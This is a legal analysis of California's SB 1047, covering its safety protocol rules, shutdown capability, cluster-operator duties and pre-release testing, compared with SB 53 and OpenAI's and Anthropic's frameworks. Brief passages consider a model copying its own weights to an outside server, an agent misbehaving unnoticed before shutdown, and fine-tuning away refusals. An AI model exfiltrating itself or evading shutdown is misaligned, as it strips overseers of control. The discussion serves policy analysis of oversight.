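The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually refers to hacking groups that work for governments. The bill defined such a threat as a highly skilled, well-resourced adversary that can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception, typically to gain a foothold in an organization's systems and then steal information or disrupt its work. The definition closely follows one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but it doesn't mention that the attacker keeps trying for a long time and adapts to the defenses. This omission would have made little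 difference, because the duty also covered "other sophisticated actors".

A successful theft would not have proved a violation, because the bill required only reasonable protections and a foreign intelligence service might break into even a well-defended company. A company that kept its model weights on a server behind a single shared password would have been in a much worse position than one that encrypted them and required several people to approve any transfer. The California Legislature's July 3 draft required protections appropriate to the risks, and the word "reasonable" appeared only in a later version.

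Until June, the duty expressly mentioned theft and the "inadvertent release or escape" of the weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced those terms with a reference to derivatives the developer controls. Theft would still clearly have counted as unauthorized access. It is less clear whether a model copying its own weights to an outside server would have counted, since no intruder would have gained access, though a court could have read the phrase broadly enough to include it.

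For an open-weight developer, the duty to protect model weights would have mattered mainly before release. The developer would have had to guard the weights during training and testing, because a thief could otherwise take a model that the developer might decide not to publish. After release, anyone could download the weights, so expensive protection for the developer's own copy would no longer have been appropriate to the risk.

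### What the protocol had to contain

The bill defined the protocol as a set of documented technical and organizational rules for managing risk across a model's life. It had to be "written and separate", which probably means a standalone document rather than passages collected from other company policies. Section 22603(a)(3) listed nine things the protocol had to do.

The protocol would have had to specify protections and procedures that, if successfully carried out, would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care. A developer with an adequate plan that its staff ignored would have met this requirement but broken the separate duty to implement the protocol. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so a sensible protocol would have tied its protections to test results, with stricter measures for more dangerous abilities.

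The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The following invented clauses show the difference between requirements that meet this standard and ones that don't.

| Vague | Checkable |
| --- | --- |
| We will carry out appropriate testing for biological risks before release and will involve outside experts where useful. | Before release, five virologists from outside the company will each spend at least 40 hours attempting the 12 tasks in Appendix B with the model's help. If any of them completes three tasks, we will not release the model until we have added safeguards and repeated the test. |

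An auditor could check the second clause against contracts, time sheets and test records. The developer could hardly violate the first, because it decides what is appropriate and useful. But a checkable clause can still be weak. An auditor could have checked a promise of one virologist for one hour just as easily. The bill dealt with weak promises through the duty of care and with vague ones through the rule on objective wording, so a protocol had to satisfy both.

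The rule would have been harder to apply to decisions that depend on judgment, such as whether mixed test results add up to an unreasonable risk. A protocol could still have named the people who decide, listed the evidence they must consider and required them to record their reasons. An outsider could then have confirmed that the developer followed this process, even if they disagreed with the decision.

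The protocol also had to identify a procedure for testing whether the covered model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". For a hosted model, the developer could reasonably have tested the version customers would use, with its filters on, as long as testers also tried to get around them. For an open-weight model, those results would have shown little about the risk, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters.

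The protocol would have had to describe in detail how the testing procedure assessed the risks of post-training modifications. A developer might have fine-tuned its model on a few hundred harmful answers to see whether it still refused harmful requests, or given it a web browser and programming tools and repeated the tests. Drafts before June 20 also required the procedure to incorporate modifications by third-party experts who were trying to demonstrate dangerous abilities, and to leave a reasonable margin for safety. The Assembly privacy committee's amendments removed both requirements, so a developer could have relied on its own staff, who know the model best but may want it to pass the tests.

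A related item concerned the use of a covered model to modify models or create another covered model in a way that might cause or materially enable critical harm. Someone could do this by training the model's weights further, or by using it to write code or do research for a new model that shares none of its weights. The wording covers both, but the second would have needed quite different tests, such as measuring how much of an AI engineer's work the model can do alone.

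Two other items would have required the protocol to describe how the developer would meet all its obligations under the bill and how it would put the required safeguards in place. The second adds little to the first. Taken literally, the first would have brought the developer's whole compliance program into the protocol, including its audits and its anonymous channel for employees, and the developer would have had to carry out everything in the protocol as written.

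The last two items were the conditions for shutting the model down and the procedure for changing the protocol. The bill let developers choose that procedure and did not require outside approval, a waiting period or a reason for a change. Suppose a model fails the virologists' test above. The developer could raise the limit from three tasks to six, release the model the next day and publish the revised protocol four weeks later. The revised protocol would still have had to meet the duty of care, and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model would still have applied. The developer would also have had to keep the old version and the date of the change, which would have been damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

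Until June, the bill also required a protocol to meet any other criteria the Frontier Model Division set in guidance. The committee removed this requirement too, so no state agency could have added to the nine items.

### How the protocol would have bound the developer

A developer would have had to "ensure" that it implemented the protocol as written, a stricter duty than taking reasonable care. If the protocol called for each virologist to spend 40 hours on a test and one spent only 38, the developer would have violated the bill even if 38 hours was plenty. The Attorney General would have had little reason to sue over such a lapse and could not have won a civil penalty for it unless it caused harm or an imminent danger. The lapse should still have appeared in the annual audit, which would have had to list any noncompliance.

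The bill would have required the developer to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors complied, and to monitor and report on implementation. It did not specify to whom they would report, so a company could have chosen its chief executive, its board or a safety committee. In the June 20 draft, this duty also included conducting audits. The July draft removed this requirement and covered independent audits in a separate subdivision.

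The bill's definition of the protocol also required it to make compliance a condition for training, operating, possessing or providing outside access to the model. This is straightforward for employees and contractors, since a team that skipped the required tests would not be allowed to launch the model. It is stranger for the company itself, because on a literal reading, a developer that missed one of its own deadlines would lose its own permission to possess the weights. A court would have been very unlikely to order the developer to delete them, and a careful developer would have given its protocol a procedure for correcting mistakes.

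Besides following the protocol, developers would have had to take reasonable care under section 22603(a)(8) to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. If researchers discovered a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer could not have ignored it just because the protocol did not cover it.

The bill would have required the developer to review the protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities and industry best practices, and to modify it if necessary. The developer would also have had to keep an unredacted copy, with records and dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available for "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use", plus five years.

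The retention period is less clear in two other situations. A model used only in-house may never become available for commercial or public use, so the period would have had no obvious start or end. With an open-weight model, others may keep offering copies long after the developer has stopped, and the bill did not specify whose offering counted. A cautious developer would have kept the protocol indefinitely.

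### Publication and redaction

The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol conspicuously and send the same version to the Attorney General. It could redact material only where this was reasonably necessary to protect one of three things:

1. public safety;
2. trade secrets;
3. information that state or federal law makes confidential.

In the invented clause, public safety would have justified hiding the 12 tasks in Appendix B, which could guide someone through the hardest steps in making a weapon, but not the number of virologists or the limit of three tasks. The trade-secret justification was the easiest to overuse, because California law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company could claim this about many of its testing methods.

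The Attorney General could have checked a redaction by requesting the unredacted protocol, which the bill exempted from the state's public records law. Calvin also expected the yearly audits to help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately. Ordinary readers would have found redactions harder to check, because the developer did not have to explain what it had removed. By contrast, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 requires developers to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. It also permits redactions for cybersecurity and national security, which SB 1047 did not list.

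The bill would have required developers to publish the protocol before training, so a new protocol could have alerted competitors that a company was about to start a very large training run. A developer could probably have avoided this by writing one protocol for all its covered models, since the bill's definition of the protocol refers to "covered models" in the plural. A developer that materially modified its protocol would have had 30 days to publish the new version and send it to the Attorney General.

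SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from making false or materially misleading statements about its protocol "in a manner that violates" California's competition laws or any other state law, so the ban covered only statements that were already illegal. SB 53 directly prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

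### Two changes from the earlier drafts

The March version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed for an April hearing, already required developers to give their protocols to the Frontier Model Division. The July draft still required this, along with an updated copy within 10 business days of any modification. The August amendments abolished the division, leaving no specialist office to read the protocols. Calvin gave that as the reason for publishing them and sending them to the Attorney General. More people would have been able to read the protocols, but by default they would have seen less than the division, which would have received the full text.

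The July draft also required the protocol to name specific tests and the results that would suffice before training began, with enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The enrolled text required only a testing procedure at that stage and required the detailed record of tests and results later, before the model's first use. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative and that developers may not be able to specify their tests in advance.

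That is a fair description of how developers test models, since a surprising result often leads to a new test. But Calvin's explanation leaves out an advantage of the old rule, which is that a developer who commits to a passing score before training cannot choose one later to fit the results. The bill could have kept this benefit by requiring developers to set provisional tests and scores before training and explain any later changes.

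### What companies published before and after

In its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly privacy committee argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, used "AI safety levels" modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic says the policy requires stronger security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. OpenAI had a similar policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version (2025) focused on three areas of capability that could create new risks of severe harm.

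Other companies followed with their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organization METR, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and security measures for model weights in 11. These policies had much of the content of an SB 1047 protocol but lacked its legal force, since a company could rewrite or abandon its policy at any time.

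SB 53 gave such documents legal force in January 2026. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's early drafts called the document a "safety and security protocol", before amendments renamed it a "frontier AI framework" and limited the requirement to large developers. A large developer must write, publish and comply with its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and risks from internal use. The ten subjects do not include shutdown conditions, and the one on cybersecurity covers only unreleased model weights.

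OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table compares the framework with what SB 1047 would have required.

| SB 1047 element | OpenAI's framework |
| --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Mostly present: encryption, monitoring, approval by several people, staff screening and outside testing. No mention of advanced persistent threats. |
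| Objective requirements | Mixed. Some deadlines are exact, but many commitments are to "appropriate" measures. |
| Testing procedure | Present. Tests before deployment help place a model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. |
| Post-training modifications | Partial. OpenAI treats a test result as a minimum, since better tools may bring out more ability, but does not describe tests of what outsiders could do by fine-tuning. |
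| Models used to build models | Partial. It names self-improvement as a source of risk but describes no specific test for it. |
| Shutdown conditions | Absent. |
| Procedure for changes | Present. It lists who may propose changes, and material ones go to board-level bodies for oversight. |
| Responsible senior staff | Partial. It makes a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance, but no particular officer. |
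| In force before training | Absent. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed, including some it uses internally. |

OpenAI wrote the framework for other laws, so the gaps are not violations, but they show how much SB 1047 would have added. An outsider can easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. OpenAI also states that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts, which does not commit it to seeking any. It decides whether a model has reached a new risk tier through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". To meet SB 1047's standard, OpenAI would have had to specify more exactly who makes that judgment and what they must record.

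In February 2026, before OpenAI published this framework, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. SB 53 requires companies to comply with their frameworks but does not require that outsiders be able to tell whether they have. Under SB 1047, a protocol whose wording left compliance unclear could itself have been a violation.

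Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's summary, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and includes tiers for evaluating models, an approach to mitigation, protection for model weights and a process for responding to incidents. These measures match SB 1047's requirements on security, testing and safeguards. The summary omits shutdown conditions and tests of modified models. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies cannot quietly abandon such commitments as models improve or competition grows.

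Both companies have kept their voluntary policies alongside the legally required ones, and both say the voluntary policies cover practices that go beyond the law. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself. SB 1047 would have encouraged the same split, because a developer would have risked a violation only for promises it put in the protocol. The bill's main check on this was a rule that let courts compare a developer's protocol with those of its rivals, which would have given developers some reason to keep some of their ambitious promises in the protocol.

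## Full shutdown capability and the duties of computing-cluster operators

Before training began, a developer would also have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of its model, according to the California Legislature's enrolled text. A full shutdown would have stopped the covered model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. A separate section of the bill would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to cut off their customers.

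### What a developer had to be able to stop

Stopping a training run is fairly simple, because the developer can end the program or cut power to the chips. Stopping a model after release is harder, because a hosted model may run as thousands of copies in several data centers, some of them owned by cloud companies, alongside customized versions for particular clients. To comply with SB 1047, the developer would have needed to know where every copy and customized version was running and be able to stop it. The developer would have been allowed to keep the weights in storage and restart the model after fixing the problem.

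The bill set no time limit beyond the word "promptly". A court would probably have judged the delay against the danger, so an hour's delay that was acceptable for a minor fault could be far too long for an agent attacking a power grid. The *Section-By-Section Summary* pointed out that the bill did not prescribe a shutdown method either. The bill did not expressly require drills, though the developer's yearly re-evaluation had to cover its "capabilities", including full shutdown.

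The bill did not specify when a developer had to shut a model down. The developer would have set its own conditions in its protocol, and a court could have ordered a shutdown by injunction.

When carrying out a full shutdown, a developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. For example, a developer might discover that its model is helping users attack banks while a hospital network relies on the same model to dispatch ambulances. It could cut off the public at once and give the hospitals an hour to switch to a backup. This would not meet the bill's definition of a full shutdown, because one version would still be running, but the bill required only the capability for a full shutdown. The duty to consider infrastructure applied at the moment of shutdown, and a developer that had not planned for the hospitals would have had few options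 by then.

The bill did not define "controlled". A developer that offered its model through another company's cloud and could switch it off there would plainly have controlled that copy. If the developer had given up that power by contract, it could have argued that the copy was outside its control and therefore exempt from the shutdown duty. A court could not easily have rejected this argument, because open-weight developers also give up control by choice, and the bill's supporters agreed that the duty did not cover copies those developers had released.

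The shutdown capability also could not have stopped a copy that someone had stolen or that the model had sent to an outside server. Those are among the situations where people would most want to stop a model, and the bill relied on cybersecurity to prevent them.

### How the definition narrowed

| Text (2024) | What had to stop | Where, or under whose control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 7 and April 16 | A covered model, including all copies and derivatives | On all computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
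| June 5 | The same | On devices held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licenses |
| June 20 | "Any" of three things: training, a covered model, all derivatives | Derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Enrolled text | "All" of the same three things | The model and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

The February version of SB 1047 did not make clear who "a person" was in its definition of full shutdown. The duty was manageable if the term meant only the developer. If it meant anyone, the developer would have had to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers, which is impossible once they have downloaded the weights. A developer without a positive safety determination might then have been unable to publish its weights lawfully. The April 16 draft left the definition unchanged.

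By June 5 the bill's definition of full shutdown covered only devices held by the original developer or a cluster operator. It no longer covered a copy on a stranger's own computer, but it still covered one that the stranger ran on a large rented cluster. The same draft had an exception for models licensed without discretion or separate negotiation, which would have included models under a standard license open to everyone.

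Some open-weight licenses would have been hard to classify. Meta's Llama 3 license let most people use the model on standard terms, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to request a license that Meta could refuse. The exception would probably have covered copies held under the standard terms, but not those held by the larger companies. The exception also referred only to "a covered model", which left some doubt about whether it applied to modified versions.

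The June 20 amendments replaced all of this with a test of control. They also introduced the word "any", which could have let a developer argue that being able to stop training was enough. The enrolled text ruled out that argument by changing "any" to "all".

The definition of full shutdown still had one small flaw, because it referred to derivatives controlled by "a developer" instead of "the developer". If Google, itself a developer, ran a copy of a Meta model, that copy would literally be controlled by a developer, though not the one that had trained it. A court would almost certainly have read the phrase to mean the model's own developer.

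### The open-source objection

CalChamber argued in June that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, because they would have to build in shutdown capabilities and might be liable for later uses they could not control. It called the license exception hard to interpret and insufficient, and said liability should rest with the user who intended harm.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded with the June 20 definition. The committee explained that developers could now put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that the duty would not cover derivatives outside their control. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

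A shutdown switch built into a model's weights would have been of little use, because whoever holds the weights chooses the software that runs them. A developer could train the model to stop responding when it receives a certain signal, but someone with the weights could block the signal or fine-tune the behavior away.

The final wording resolved the complaint about shutdown, because a developer that published its model's weights would have needed to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, such as those running its hosted service.

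The wording did not resolve CalChamber's complaint about liability. Before release, developers would still have had to add safeguards and withhold an unreasonably risky model, and being unable to shut a model down afterward would even have counted against releasing it. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its hosted model can quickly withdraw it, while a company that has published the weights cannot, so it needs to be more confident beforehand. This puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage comes from publishing the weights and would exist under any law that required developers to be careful.

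### Shutdown in later law and practice

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The proposal would not have required them to have that ability. The enacted law omits the disclosure requirement. A large developer's framework must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it need not mention shutdown.

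Shutdown capability came up again in 2026 after AI models from several companies were involved in security incidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had halted some internal activities involving a new model, and that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

OpenAI has since built a system much like the one SB 1047 would have required, at least for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes other layers of protection, including keeping research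 models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and closely monitoring models in internal use.

Thirty-five seconds would surely count as prompt. But that time is measured from the decision to intervene, so if nobody notices an agent's misconduct for eight hours, the agent can keep acting for eight hours and 35 seconds. SB 1047's requirement likewise concerned how quickly a developer could carry out a shutdown, not how quickly it would detect a problem. The bill would also have covered pretraining runs, which produce no output of this kind, and the copies that serve customers.

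OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. This is sensible for research, where an unnecessary halt wastes some time and money. For the ambulance service, the same design would turn a fault in Control Room into an outage, the sort of disruption the bill would have required developers to consider.

### Which computing clusters counted

Section 22604 applied to operators of computing clusters. A cluster had to have a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, have data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and be usable for training AI. Its machines also had to be "transitively connected", so if one machine was linked to a second and the second to a third, all three belonged to the same cluster.

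A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would just meet the speed threshold. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The bill did not specify a number format, but "theoretical maximum" most naturally means the speed in the fastest format, which lowers the number of chips required.

| Chip and number format | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 |
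| --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2×10^15 | 50,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25×10^15 | About 44,000 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5×10^15 | About 22,000 |

Developers could still have trained covered models on smaller clusters. A cluster of 40,000 H100s falls below the threshold even when its speed is measured with 8-bit numbers, yet it could perform 10^26 operations in about 72 days using 16-bit numbers. Its operator would have had no duty to identify the customer, but the customer would have had all of a developer's duties.

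SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster closely follows the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but the order covered only machines in a single data center. The bill had no such condition, so several data centers with fast enough links could have counted as one cluster.

### What operators had to do

An operator's duties began when a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model". The operator needed written policies and procedures for:

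1. obtaining the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
2. assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
3. checking this information and repeating the assessment before each use, if the customer repeatedly used that much computing power;
4. keeping the internet addresses from which the customer gained access, with the date and time of each access;
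5. keeping records of its actions under these rules for seven years and giving them to the Attorney General on request;
6. promptly shutting down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

The word "sufficient" is hard to apply without a time period, because even 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform 10^26 operations in about eight years. The sensible reading is that the customer's total use had to be large enough, but an operator might not have known the total in advance. At the same utilization, a customer renting 10,000 H100s month by month would reach 10^26 operations in the tenth month, long after the operator should have verified the customer's identity.

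The fine-tuning threshold would have added another difficulty, because a customer that already had a covered model could create a new one by fine-tuning it with only 3×10^25 operations. The 100,000-chip cluster could perform that many in under nine days. A cautious operator would have identified any customer buying enough computing power to reach this lower threshold.

An operator that concluded its customer was training a covered model would not have had to refuse the business, check that the customer had a safety protocol or notify the state. The Attorney General would have had to ask for the operator's records, which might have revealed little. According to the *Summary*, operators would have had to hand over records of their own actions but not their customer records. The bill's wording supports this reading, although a record that an operator had assessed a particular company would presumably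 name the company. Operators could also have limited the personal information they collected, for example by asking a business for corporate contact details instead of an employee's.

The operator duties would not have applied to a company training models on its own cluster, because it had no customer, but the company would already have had a developer's duties. If it rented a cluster instead, both it and the operator would have needed a way to stop the training run, and the operator's would have worked without the developer's cooperation. Unlike the developer's duty, the operator's had no clause about critical infrastructure. It also was not limited to covered models, so an operator would have needed to be able to stop every model a qualifying customer was running on the cluster, including small ones that posed no risk.

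The February version of the bill would have required operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, and to have a shutdown capability only "in the event of an emergency". The June 20 amendments changed "deploy" to "train" and removed the reference to emergencies. They also replaced a yearly check of customer information with one before each use. Earlier drafts also required operators to publish uniform prices, but the enrolled text did not.

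An operator could have shut down some open-weight copies that the original developer no longer controlled, but only when the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fits on a single server with eight H100s when its weights are stored as 8-bit numbers, so most people running downloaded copies would have been well below the threshold for the operator's duties.

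## Testing before use and the bar on unreasonably risky models

Once training had started, a developer could have kept testing and improving a covered model indefinitely. Before using the model for anything else, the developer would have had four more duties under section 22603(b) of the California Legislature's enrolled text. Section 22603(c) would also have banned the developer from using or releasing the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

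### What counted as use

A developer would have had to meet the four duties before making a covered model or derivative available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". The duties would also have applied before the developer used the model for a purpose "not exclusively related to" training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with state or federal law. They would therefore have covered a company's other internal uses of the model.

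The word "exclusively" made this a strict test, as some examples show.

| Activity | Were the duties triggered? |
| --- | --- |
| Engineers run the model on test questions | No, this is evaluation |
| An outside laboratory tests the model for weapons risks | No, this is also evaluation |
| The model produces attempts for its own reinforcement learning | No, this is training |
| Staff use the model for their ordinary programming and report its faults | Yes, because the work has a second purpose |
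| The model writes code or training data for its successor | Yes, because the exception covers only the model's own training |
| 50,000 volunteers try a "research preview" | Almost certainly, because this is public use whatever the developer calls it |

The successor example matters most for an AI company because one of its first uses for a strong new model will likely be developing the next one.

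The exception for legal compliance was broader than it needed to be. It presumably would have let developers run a model to meet the bill's own requirements, but it was not limited to those. Read literally, it would also have let a company use an untested model to prepare its tax returns.

The California Legislature's July 3 draft required developers to fulfill the duties before "using" a covered model, with no exceptions. Assessing a model requires running it, so on a literal reading, a developer had to finish the assessment before it was allowed to run the model. Mowshowitz explained the August wording as a way to prevent this kind of catch-22.

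The July draft's ban was narrower than its duties. It applied only to developers that used a risky model "commercially or publicly" or made one available for such use. Foley & Lardner noted that the ban did not mention private or nonprofit use, which left its effect on in-house models unclear. A company that used a model to write software for sale might have been using it commercially, but a company that used it only for research would have had a good argument that its use was not commercial. If that argument held, the developer could have assessed the model, found the risk unreasonable and lawfully kept using it in-house. The enrolled text closed this gap by making the ban apply in the same circumstances as the duties.

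The words "foreseeably public" were also new in August. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A developer that shared a covered model's weights as widely would have struggled to argue that such a leak was unforeseeable.

### The four duties

The developer would first have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. For example, it could have given 20 novices the model and another 20 only search engines and weaker AI models, then asked both groups to plan the production of a biological weapon. If experts judged 12 plans from the first group workable and only one from the second, the model would probably have been reasonably capable of materially enabling the harm. The second group would have needed search engines and weaker models because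 the bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model.

Finding in testing that a model could cause or enable critical harm would not by itself have blocked its release, because the ban depended on the risk that remained after safeguards. A developer would therefore have done best to test the model with its refusals and filters off, to measure its ability, and again with them on, to see how well they worked.

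The assessment duty referred only to the covered model, not its derivatives, so it is unclear whether a developer that released a new fine-tuned version every month would have had to assess each one separately. But the developer would have had to follow a protocol that included a procedure for evaluating the risks of derivatives.

The second duty was to record the tests and their results, "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, though not necessarily the results. For the novice trial, that would have meant keeping the tasks, the scoring rules, the model version, the tools each group had and how the developer recruited participants. Third parties would still have needed access to the model to repeat the trial. The qualifier makes allowance for improvised tests, such as an expert probing the model for weeks and following up whatever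 looks promising. The developer would have had to keep the records for as long as it kept the protocol.

The enrolled text required developers to record and keep the results of their safety tests but not to publish them, although Mowshowitz wrote in his guide that they would have to. Some of this information would have become public in the redacted audit reports. The bill expressly let the Attorney General request the protocol and the audit report but not the test records, which the state could still have sought in an investigation or lawsuit.

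Third, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. For a hosted model, these might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and checking who the customers are. For an agent used in-house, limits on its access to company systems would matter more. The duty covered derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them, so an open-weight developer had to consider safeguards that could still work after release, such as leaving dangerous virology papers out of the training data.

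Mowshowitz pointed out that developers did not have to make unreasonable efforts. He thought a developer that could not take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards had a real problem with its plan and should stop until it had fixed it. That is sound advice, but the duty of care alone would not always have required a developer to stop, so the bill also needed a ban.

The fourth duty was to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could accurately and reliably attribute the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harms, to them. For example, a hosting company could keep logs linking each output to an account, or give its agents an identifier that other websites can read. Without this duty, a developer might have benefited from keeping poor records, because nobody could show that its model had helped with an attack.

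Attribution is much harder with open weights. A developer can watermark a model's text with a hidden statistical pattern, but a user who runs the weights can often remove it by changing the software or fine-tuning the model. The bill allowed for this with two qualifiers, reasonable care and reasonable possibility. Mowshowitz contrasted the bill with AB 3211, another 2024 California bill, which he criticized for demanding 99 percent reliable watermarks.

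### From "refrain" to "shall not"

The ban depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed, while the duties on safeguards and attribution depended on how carefully the developer had acted. A developer could therefore have violated the ban while meeting those duties, or the reverse.

| | Risk is reasonable | Risk is unreasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer took reasonable care | Lawful | Violates the ban |
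| Developer was careless | Violates the duty of care | Violates both |

The bottom left cell describes a lucky developer, which installs poor safeguards on a model that turns out to be fairly harmless. The top right cell describes an unlucky one, which might test thoroughly and install good filters, only for researchers to publish a simple trick that defeats them. This developer was not careless, but the ban would have applied to continued use as well as first use. Once the developer knew about the trick, it could not have kept offering the model unchanged if the risk had become unreasonable.

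Only the developer was subject to the ban, not companies that downloaded its model.

The ban went through three main forms:

| Text (2024) | Wording | Use it covered | Risk it addressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 5 | "Refrain from" | Starting commercial, public or widespread use | That an individual "may be able to use" the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm |
| July 3 | "Shall not" | Commercial or public use | That the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" critical harm |
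| Enrolled text | "Shall not" | Any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, or making the model available for commercial or public use | That the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed "shall refrain" to "shall not". It cited a dictionary that defines "refrain" as keeping oneself from doing something, especially from following a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best not to release a dangerous model. This argument is weak because "shall" made refraining mandatory, just as a court order to refrain from doing something prohibits doing it. Still, "shall not" is clearer, and the change had no drawback.

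The same amendment made a more useful correction by extending the ban on use to harm the model might cause on its own. The June 5 wording covered the risk that "an individual" might misuse the model, but it did not cover autonomous harm, as the ban on training quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* did. The new wording referred to harm the model could "cause or enable".

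In August the Legislature changed "can" to "will". The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), which sets the last two versions side by side, has "will" in the August 22 text. The difference is easiest to see by breaking the risk into two parts:

Chance of harm = chance that the model has the ability × chance that the ability leads to harm

The second part includes the chance that someone wants to cause harm, gets past the safeguards and succeeds. If the novice trial shows that a model can help with a biological weapon, the first part is close to 1. Under the July wording, the Attorney General could have argued that this was enough to bar release, since the model "can" enable the harm. Under the enrolled wording, the second part also counts, so a developer whose safeguards cut it to 1 in a million would have a good case for release.

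Despite the word "will," the ban could have applied even when harm was unlikely, because the clause required only an unreasonable risk that harm will happen. For a harm as large as mass casualties, a risk well below 1 percent can be unreasonable.

### Why this was not a licensing scheme

Under SB 1047, a developer would have run its own tests and judged the risk itself, without needing official permission to train, use or release a model. Its first statement to the Attorney General would have been due no later than 30 days after the first use, and no agency would have had to read it before the developer could continue. Under a licensing scheme, by contrast, a company needs an official's permission before it acts. A drug company, for example, must generally wait for the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a new drug before selling it.

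Amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee denied in June that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime", but its amendments came closer to one than any later version did. Although a private firm would have issued the certificate, a developer that could not get one could not have lawfully released its model. The July draft replaced this requirement with a yearly audit that did not delay release.

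The state could still have intervened early by asking a court for an injunction, but the Attorney General would have had to show why the model should be held back. Under a licensing scheme, the company has to persuade the regulator instead.

The lack of a license would also have left developers uncertain. A licensed company knows that a regulator has accepted its evidence. Under SB 1047, nobody could have confirmed in advance that a model's risk was reasonable, and a court might have disagreed with the developer after a disaster. A cautious company might have preferred a slower system that gave it a definite answer.

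### One model in several settings

Suppose a developer runs the novice trial with a new model's refusals turned off and gets the result above, 12 workable plans against one. It then turns on all its safeguards, and expert testers spend six weeks trying to get around them but obtain only harmless fragments. The filters run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. The refusals are part of the weights, but the developer finds it can remove them with $500 of fine-tuning.

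The model is reasonably capable of materially enabling a critical harm, and the developer must record that finding. What the developer may do next depends on the setting.

| Setting | Likely result | What stays arguable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More training and testing | Allowed | Whether a large trial is still a "reasonable evaluation" |
| Use by the developer's own staff, with safeguards on | Allowed if the weights are secure | How many people may use a version without refusals |
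| Hosted service, with safeguards on | Allowed | How reliable the safeguards must be, and how quickly the developer must respond when one fails |
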